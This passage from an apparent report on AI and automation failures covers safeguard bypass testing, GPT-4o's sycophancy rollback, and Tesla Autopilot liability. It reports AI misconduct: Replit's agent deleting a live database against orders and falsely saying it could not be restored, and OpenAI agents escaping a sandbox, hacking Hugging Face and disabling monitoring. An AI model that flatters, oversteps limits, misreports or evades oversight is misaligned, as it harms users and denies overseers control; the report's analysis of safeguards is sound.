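Most evidence about missed requests comes from people trying to break the safeguards. Before launch, an external bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In another outside tester's trial, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests.

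These results suggest that an attack takes a lot of work, but they don't measure how often the classifiers miss requests in everyday use. Misses are hard to count because they raise no alert and Opus doesn't take over. Anthropic now stores all traffic from its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that the classifiers missed, which reduces business customers' privacy.

### Rollback: GPT-4o in April 2025

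OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions two days later as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about a day.

OpenAI said in early May that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it.

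The trial was a poor check because it and the training both relied on what users liked, and people often like flattery. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have produced stronger evidence for the update.

As on the A320, rollback was a good response because an update had introduced the problem and the old version was still available. But the old version may also have flattered users, to a lesser degree. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a complaint that treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, not the result of one bad update. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That alone is weak evidence, since "yes" is often the right answer. If Florida is right, the rollback removed the excess flattery but left the underlying tendency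 in place. It also couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already acted on.

### Withdrawal: 12 June to 1 July 2026

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Formally this was a restriction, because Americans could have kept using the models.

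Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew access for everyone. Waymo didn't have this problem with California's freeway ban because its maps already marked the boundary.

The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass shouldn't be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that under that standard, nobody could release a new frontier model. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws.

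Those tests are Anthropic's own, but they make the case for withdrawing only these two models look weak. The government may still have had reason to act before anyone had run the tests, since a small gap in the safeguards can be the first sign of a larger one. That reason would have made a short pause easier to defend than one of almost three weeks.

The tests also raise doubts about how much the remedy helps. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. If Opus can find the same flaws, rerouting adds little protection in this case. Rerouting is more useful for requests that only Fable could fulfil.

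Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, but customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

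Little is known about the damage to customers. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but published no count of interrupted projects or lost revenue. Subscribers' plans were to include Fable 5 at no extra cost for 14 days, but they lost ten of those days. When the model returned, their plans covered it for another week, up to half of their weekly usage limits. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, so programmers could use the model for somewhat less than before.

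The harm was probably limited because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A company whose software already worked with Opus 4.8 could switch to it and accept weaker results. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, that fallback would have disappeared too, and only a model from another supplier would have helped. Even that might not be enough if the government acts against several suppliers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

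Customers can't easily plan for the next order because they don't know what would trigger it. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework for advanced models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only" and says that the administration reportedly finalised it in early August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, among other things. By contrast, California specified in its freeway order what evidence Waymo would need to have the order lifted.

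### Agents: the deleted database at Replit

Switching off an agent after it has made a mistake may be too late to prevent harm, because an agent acts by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the database could not be restored, but when Lemkin tried to restore it, it worked.

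Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said Replit would automatically separate test data from live data. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss, and he pointed to the existing function for restoring a project from a backup.

Lemkin's instruction failed because it was only text for the agent to process. Whatever made the agent issue a wrong command could also make it disregard the instruction. A permission works differently because another system enforces it. If the agent's login can't delete live records, the database rejects the command even if nobody foresaw the mistake, whether it came from a misunderstanding, a software bug or a malicious document the agent had read. SORA's limits on where a drone can fall follow the same reasoning, since they apply regardless of why the drone failed.

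Permissions also make it possible to calculate the worst case. A customer-service agent that can issue at most 20 refunds a day, of up to $50 each, can't lose more than $1,000 a day in refunds, however it behaves. The daily total has to be capped as well as each refund, because an agent can issue thousands of small refunds in an hour. The $1,000 limit is also per shop, so if 500 shops run the same agent and a faulty update reaches them all, they could lose up to $500,000 a day in total.

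The calculation holds only if the agent can't change its own permissions or borrow someone else's. It also leaves out harm from permitted actions, which depends largely on whether anyone can reverse them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a test copy | Yes, by making a new copy | No access to live data |
| Deleting live records | Back to the last backup | No permission to delete |
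| Paying a supplier | Sometimes, if the recipient or bank cooperates | Daily spending cap |
| Sending an email | No | Drafts only |
| Disclosing private data | No | No access to the data, or no outside connection |

A backup limits how much data is permanently lost. If a shop takes 200 orders an hour and backs up its database hourly, it can still lose up to 200 orders when the database is deleted. The agent must also be unable to change or delete the backup. If its login can delete both the database and the backups, one mistake could destroy everything, so the two copies would have a β close to 1.

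A planning-only mode prevents direct damage only until someone approves the plan. A person who approves 100 sensible plans in a row may not read the next one carefully. It makes sense to require approval only for actions in the lower rows of the table and let the agent work freely on test copies.

### Failing the task

Permissions always have gaps, and an agent trying to finish a task may find one. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, addresses this by ranking human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around its limits.

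This is a sensible default, because a failed task is visible and someone can decide whether to widen the permissions. An agent that works around a limit leaves its owner believing that the limit still holds. But the rule governs the model's own behaviour, so it can fail along with the model, as Lemkin's instruction did. It is useful alongside permissions but doesn't adequately replace them. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

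An agent that fails also needs a safe state to end in, much as a self-driving car needs a minimal risk condition. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in both places and some in neither. The usual solution is to group the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. This works within a single database, but it can't undo emails the agent has already sent.

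### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models.

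The state says that three kinds of protection were missing or inadequate:

- OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from models during training and experiments, although it applies them to the models it releases.
- The test environment was flawed, so it didn't keep the agents in.
- Monitoring was too weak. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

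Companies have a fair reason to remove a model's own safeguards for testing, since they can't find out what the model is capable of if it refuses the test. But then only the test environment and the monitoring contain the model, so both need to be stronger than they would be for a released product.

Monitors may also share the agents' weaknesses, since the studies of correlated errors found that AI models often make the same mistakes. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) notes testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An agent may also be able to disable its monitor, which would then be of little use as a separate layer. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports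 the state's claim that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event. But judging how dangerous testing is would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious the other incidents were. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding that sort of detail from state investigators.

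OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The first point may be true, but neither it nor the later improvements rebut the allegation that particular protections were missing in July. The improvements are relevant to what a court should now order.

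No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes to its practices and make it give up profits from them. He argues in the complaint that businesses and the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from an AI company's experiments. Hugging Face has already borne some of that cost, and the remedies Boone describes don't include compensation for it.

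## Benavides v. Tesla: liability for use outside the envelope

California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties and court orders, but victims of an automated system usually have to sue for compensation themselves. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, described it as the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads its own manual ruled out, although the car could have blocked it there.

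### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely agreed on. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on, so the car kept its lane and controlled its own speed. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. The car kept steering. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, a message on the display warned that the cruise control wouldn't brake.

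McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple.

The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car didn't brake or sound a warning. Tesla says the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and couldn't control the brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert. At 62 mph a car covers about 46 m in that time, roughly the distance it needs to stop if the driver brakes instantly, so the handover came too late to be useful.

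Tesla did restrict inattentive drivers. After three warnings in one drive, a driver got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of that drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and then using Autopilot again, on average two and a half minutes later. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

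McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road and stop at signs, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

### What the victims had to prove

McGee's own liability was for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The victims sued him separately and settled, as Fortune (2025) reported. They relied on strict liability against Tesla, under which a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was.

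Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

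Only the second test therefore requires a feasible safer design, and Bloom confirmed that the victims could win on the first without one. In practice, such a design helps with both, since jurors are more likely to believe that people expect a protection if another car already has it.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn. Tesla argued that everyone knows driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, call it safer than a human driver. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention what could happen otherwise, so she regarded them as closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention injury and death. McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat the claim,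 but the victims argued that Tesla had made it hard to find on the touchscreen, and Bloom left that to the jury.

The judge dismissed a claim of defective manufacture because that covers only an item that differs from its intended design, and nothing suggested that McGee's Autopilot differed from anyone else's. The victims argued that the law hadn't yet settled how to classify mistakes in AI software, but she was not persuaded. A flaw shared by every copy of a program will therefore usually count as a design defect in Florida.

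### How an unused restriction became evidence

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider. The victims' engineering expert, Alan Moore, argued that Tesla could easily have prevented Autosteer from operating there. He and a second expert, Mary Cummings, gave evidence on several separate points.

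| Evidence | What it helped to show |
|---|---|
| The manual limited Autosteer to highways | The road was outside the operating envelope |
| The car knew the class of road and capped its speed there | Tesla could have enforced the limit |
| Autosteer already refused to work with a door open or a seat belt undone | Tesla didn't leave every safety decision to the driver |
| Cadillac confined its Super Cruise system to suitable roads | The restriction was practical in 2019 |
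| Crash investigators had recommended such limits | Tesla knew of the danger |

The recommendation in the last row, H-17-41, came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. The board told carmakers to add safeguards that limit such systems "to those conditions for which they were designed". It sent its report to six carmakers, including Tesla, which didn't respond. The board can't force a company to act, and Tesla maintains that NHTSA later rejected the advice. But a company that has received such a recommendation can't easily claim it was unaware of the problem.

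The boundary would have limited Autosteer to highways, roughly the reverse of Waymo's freeway ban, and would have been just as easy to enforce using the map. It wouldn't have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone, but he would have had to steer, and Moore argued that this would have made him pay more attention.

This use of evidence could tempt a company to describe the operating envelope vaguely, so that nobody can show the company ignored it. But a vague manual is a poor warning, which would weaken the company's defence that it warned drivers.

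US courts generally don't accept safety measures that a company adds after an accident, such as new restrictions, as proof that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Judges can still admit evidence of these measures for other purposes, such as showing that a measure was feasible when the company disputes that.

### Tesla's defence

In a 71-page motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the Cadillac was the only car in 2019 with such a boundary, while more than 70 models with driver assistance had none. Tesla also argued that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use these systems, and that the Cadillac was a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed carefully chosen roads.

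Industry custom is useful evidence of what consumers expected but weaker evidence of what was safe, since a whole industry can omit a cheap precaution. The Cadillac comparison also works partly against Tesla. If a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel needs a boundary, a hands-on system may need one as well when drivers trust it too much.

Tesla's argument about the cause of the crash is harder to answer. McGee knew the junction, had stopped there dozens of times, and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla said its sensors had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Moore conceded that McGee could have been using his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. Nobody can test what McGee would have done in a car that made him steer. However, Florida law requires only that the defect was more likely than not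 a substantial factor, and a crash can have more than one cause.

The victims also claimed that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. Tesla replied that emergency braking in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that no car on sale could have prevented this crash at that speed. It added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. This defence is stronger than Tesla's defence about roads, because Tesla could already restrict Autosteer by road class.

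### The verdict and the appeal

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.3 million, which implies a total of about $128 million. McGee's share was about $86 million, which the victims can't collect from Tesla. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

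Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that, with the same division of fault, a driver suing over his own injuries would have received nothing in most states. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but didn't bar their claim.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

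Punitive damages account for much of the money at stake. Florida normally limits them to three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla calculates that limit from only its own share of those damages. If the limit were based on the full $128 million in compensatory damages, it would be about $385 million, and the punitive award would be below it.

| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
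|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.3m | $200m | $242.3m |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.3m | $126.9m | $169.2m |
| No more than Tesla's share | $42.3m | $42.3m | $84.6m |
| No punitive damages | $42.3m | None | $42.3m |
| Tesla isn't liable | None | None | None |

Tesla says the US Constitution requires at least the reduction in the third row. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment.

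Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if the company showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because it considered the technology state of the art. Bloom distinguished that case because the Benavides record also contained evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted the system. Tesla argues that this evidence was discredited at trial and that the case should be decided under *Banner*.

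The appeals court may never rule on the road boundary. The jury heard three theories of defective design as well as the claim about warnings, and Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if even one of them lacks sufficient evidence. The braking theory is probably the weakest, so the court could order a new trial because of it even if the verdict rested mainly on the others.

### A flaw that nobody had noticed

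Tesla had at least received advice about where drivers should use Autopilot. A hidden software flaw is a harder case, because every car may have it before anyone can warn the company.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so two cars with identical software could fall under different rules if one went on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it comes in a machine or over the internet, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company remains responsible for updates under its control and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe.

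Liability is strict, but victims must still prove the defect, their injury and the link between the two. The new rules make this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the victim need only show that what they can't prove is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut these presumptions. In Florida, by contrast, the victims needed experts to establish a design defect. They also accused Tesla of withholding data from the crash, though Tesla says Bloom found neither bad faith nor harm to their case.

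Under the directive, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the same defence in the old directive. It held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company or its industry knew. The maker of the delivery robot that mistakes floodwater for tarmac would probably fail this test, because its designers could have found the flaw in an afternoon of testing with a hose.

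The directive would give a very different result from Florida law on the facts of Benavides. Under the directive, a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes an injured bystander. If a court found Autopilot defective, Tesla would owe the full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. The directive provides for no punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for pain and grief.

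Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Some differences between states will remain even after they have all finished. Finland and Luxembourg didn't allow the undiscoverable-defect defence under the old directive, and the new one lets states keep such exceptions.

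The new directive also drops the cap on total liability, which matters especially when one flaw injures many people. The old directive let member states limit what a maker owed in total for injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. Under that limit, if 51 people each suffered €2 million in damage, the total would be €102 million, and each would receive about 83% of what they were owed.

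### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets the victim avoid most of these questions. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. It may refuse to pay for the owner's injuries if the owner failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety.

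The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the rules for which cars count as self-driving. For each authorised type, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government aims to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

Neither Act would have covered McGee's car as self-driving, because Autopilot needed constant supervision. His ordinary motor insurer would have had to compensate the victims. But the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which is relevant to the name "Autopilot".

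To recover from the maker, the insurer has to rely on older law, mainly the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and negligence. The Act imposes strict liability, but it has its own defence for undiscoverable defects, and it is uncertain how far it covers software supplied separately from a machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

### One injury in January, fifty in March

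Suppose a company sells 20,000 self-driving cars in 2027, all with the same software. The cars mistake the mirrored side of a rare type of lorry trailer for open road. In January 2028 one car hits such a trailer and injures a person. The company's engineers find the cause by mid-February. A repair will take until April, but the company could restrict the cars to slow city streets within a day. It leaves them as they are. In March a haulage firm puts hundreds of the trailers on the road, and crashes caused by the flaw injure 50 more people. Each injury leads to damages of 2 million in the local currency.

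In Florida, the design test is almost the same for both months. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) stresses that jurors must consider what science and industry knew when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened. What the company learned in February therefore doesn't make the original design any worse. That knowledge matters for claims that the company failed to warn owners, and most of all for punitive damages, because the company knew of a deadly danger and chose not to restrict the cars.

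Under the EU directive, the company must pay the January victim unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the flaw. That would be difficult, because a test with a mirrored trailer would have revealed it. The defence would fail against the March victims, because the company would have to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable for the whole time the product was under its control. That includes the time when it could still update the software, and the flaw was known by mid-February.

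In Britain, the insurer pays all 51 victims. Under the 1987 Act, the maker's defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable when it supplied the car, so if the company has a good defence for January, it also has one for March. The insurer would therefore do better to sue for negligence over March, because a careful company would have restricted the cars in February.

| | January: one victim | March: fifty victims |
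|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2 million from the company, if the jury finds a defect | 100 million, and perhaps up to 300 million more in punitive damages |
| EU directive | 2 million from the company, unless the flaw was undiscoverable | 100 million, without that defence |
| Britain | 2 million from the insurer, which may not recover it | 100 million from the insurer, which can probably recover it |

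A real company rarely has such clear knowledge after one crash. If its engineers blame a dirty sensor in January, they may honestly believe in March that the cars are safe. That belief would count for little under the EU test, which concerns what anyone could have discovered with the available data. In negligence, a court would consider whether a reasonable company would have investigated further. If another Cruise car had dragged someone in the three weeks after the company's 2023 crash, Cruise would have had a weak defense under either test, because its own engineers had asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet.

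If the company restricted the cars in February and only five people were hurt in March, it would save 90 million in compensation under the EU rules and be in a much better position against a negligence claim or punitive damages. The restriction's one legal drawback in the EU is that courts can consider a recall or similar safety measure when they decide whether a product was defective, but this is minor compared with 45 more injuries.

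### Does strict liability improve fallbacks?

The Chamber, other business groups and an insurers' association argue that the Benavides verdict will discourage useful technology. They say the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, so a cautious company might add none. Tesla makes the same argument and adds that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting everyone else.

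Electrek takes the opposite view. It sees punitive damages as finally making a company pay for overselling its driver assistance for a decade, though it acknowledges that the argument about innovation has serious academic support. There is also a case for strict liability without punishment, since the maker can restrict a car's software and bystanders have no say in what a passing car uses. Under negligence, a company may feel safe once it does what its competitors do, and in 2019 nearly all of them left out the boundary.

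Strict liability makes a company pay for the injuries its product causes but doesn't reward it for those it prevents. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents ten injuries a year and causes two. The company may have to pay for the two, while the ten people who stayed unhurt don't know they benefited. If buyers won't pay enough extra for safety, the company may drop a system that prevents more injuries than it causes.

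But it can also restrict the system to highways, and whether that helps depends on where the ten prevented injuries would have happened.

| Injuries prevented on rural roads | Net benefit with no boundary | Net benefit on highways only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 8 fewer injuries | 9 fewer injuries |
| 3 of 10 | 8 fewer injuries | 7 fewer injuries |

Strict liability pushes the company towards the same choice in both rows of the table, but that choice is safer in the first row and leads to more injuries in the second. Tesla argued that the victims never showed that a boundary would make driving safer overall, and the table shows why that matters. But Tesla had the driving data to determine whether it would, and the victims didn't. A rule that makes the company disclose such data, as the EU directive can, would help courts tell the two cases apart.

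## Insuring one failure that hits many customers

A company that owes damages to fifty people because of one software flaw will usually want an insurer to pay. Insurers can handle fifty unrelated claims in a year, but fifty thousand claims from a single event could ruin them. Under Britain's rule that the insurer pays first, every injury claim from a flawed fleet would go to motor insurers, perhaps within days.

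Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from that figure, is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies run the same AI agent and the only danger is a flaw in it. Each company's risk is still 1% and the expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

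EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

| Cause of the losses | Average claims per year | Standard deviation | Highest claims in all but 1 year in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | $10m | $3.1m | $19m |
| One shared flaw causes 5% | $10m | $22m | $18m |
| One shared flaw causes all | $10m | $99m | $1,000m |

If investors want an 8% annual return on the capital they put up to cover losses beyond the expected claims, the insurer has to add about $720 to each $10,000 premium in the first row and about $79,000 in the last. Few customers would pay an extra $79,000. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the same flaw would hit the new customers too.

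In the middle row, the shared flaw strikes once in 2,000 years. This is too rare to affect a 1-in-200 test, so the insurer could comfortably meet the capital rule and still face a $1 billion loss.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Insurers call the risk of one failure hitting many customers "exposure accumulation", and Munich Re's *Cloud Outages* ranks cloud service failures among its most significant sources in cyber insurance. One of the largest recent examples began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, when many customers lost access to Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook. The impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft declared the incident resolved on 14 November, after clearing the backlog of mail.

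In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the failure to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online. It said three conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The servers would normally have coped with all three at once.

An update had introduced the defect in July. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect did more harm on machines with many cores.

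The servers' fallback then spread the failure. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which had the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists a failed containment system among the causes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 servers share a load equal to the full capacity of 80, and the defect freezes any server that is more than 95% full. The rest would freeze once 16 servers were out of service, so if 14 were already out, two more failures would be enough.

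Rollback had worked for the A320 but was too slow here. Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. Servers that came back online froze again under the waiting traffic.

### What a policy pays for a day without email

A customer that lost income in the outage could claim only if its policy covered a technical failure at an outside provider, so one firm could be paid while another with the same loss was not. *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies* (Daly, 2026) quotes Joshua Gold, a lawyer, as saying that some policies cover any disruption, others cover only disruption by an attacker, and both kinds are very common.

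Insurers also usually don't pay for the first hours of an outage, called the waiting period. Suppose a freight broker takes same-day bookings by email and loses $5,000 an hour during an outage. A 24-hour outage costs it $120,000. It can claim $80,000 if the waiting period is eight hours, or $60,000 if it is twelve.

The insurer may then argue that many of those customers booked a day later. If 70% did, the broker lost only $1,500 an hour, and the claim falls to $24,000 or $18,000. If the broker has also agreed to bear the first $25,000 of any loss, the insurer pays nothing.

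Waiting periods also make insured losses grow faster than the length of an outage. With an eight-hour wait, insurance covers two hours of a 10-hour outage and 12 hours of a 20-hour outage, so doubling the outage's length multiplies the covered time by six. Sasha Romanosky of the think tank RAND told Daly that this outage could help researchers learn how losses grow with time, because it lasted longer than earlier ones.

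### Why the loss estimates differ

Early estimates of what insurers would pay ranged widely.

| Estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| CyberCube, a risk-modelling firm | Probably under $100m, at most $350m |
| Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency | $300m to $500m |
| Kovrr or Acrisure | $700m |
| Euler ILS, an investment manager | $100m to $1bn |
| Cyberwrite's stress test | $740m to $850m |

Sources disagree on who produced the $700 million figure. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) credits it to the broker Acrisure. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, credits it to the modelling firm Kovrr, with a range of $300 million to $1.4 billion.

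CyberCube's estimate is low because it assumes that most businesses can earn money without email for a day. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* reports that CyberCube found many complaints about inconvenience but almost none about lost revenue. CyberCube attributed the outage to a network capacity upgrade. Microsoft's final report doesn't support this, but the difference hardly affects the estimate because either cause is a technical failure, not an attack.

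Cyberwrite, which sells risk analysis to insurers, deliberately made the opposite assumption, treating every Exchange Online customer in its sample as unable to earn anything for 24 hours. This produced a business loss of $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion. Cyberwrite then applied typical policy terms and the share of companies that buy such cover, which left insurers with about a tenth of the loss. It calls the result an upper bound, but Kovrr's range extends well above it. The bound depends on these assumptions, and it would double if twice as many companies had the right cover.

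Companies with revenue of at least $1 billion made up 4% of the Exchange Online customers in Cyberwrite's sample but accounted for more than 70% of the modelled loss. An insurer therefore learns more by asking its few largest clients how they take customer orders than by counting every client that uses Outlook.

### The CrowdStrike precedent

Insurers had faced something similar on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20, according to Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance actuaries. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals lost access to their systems.

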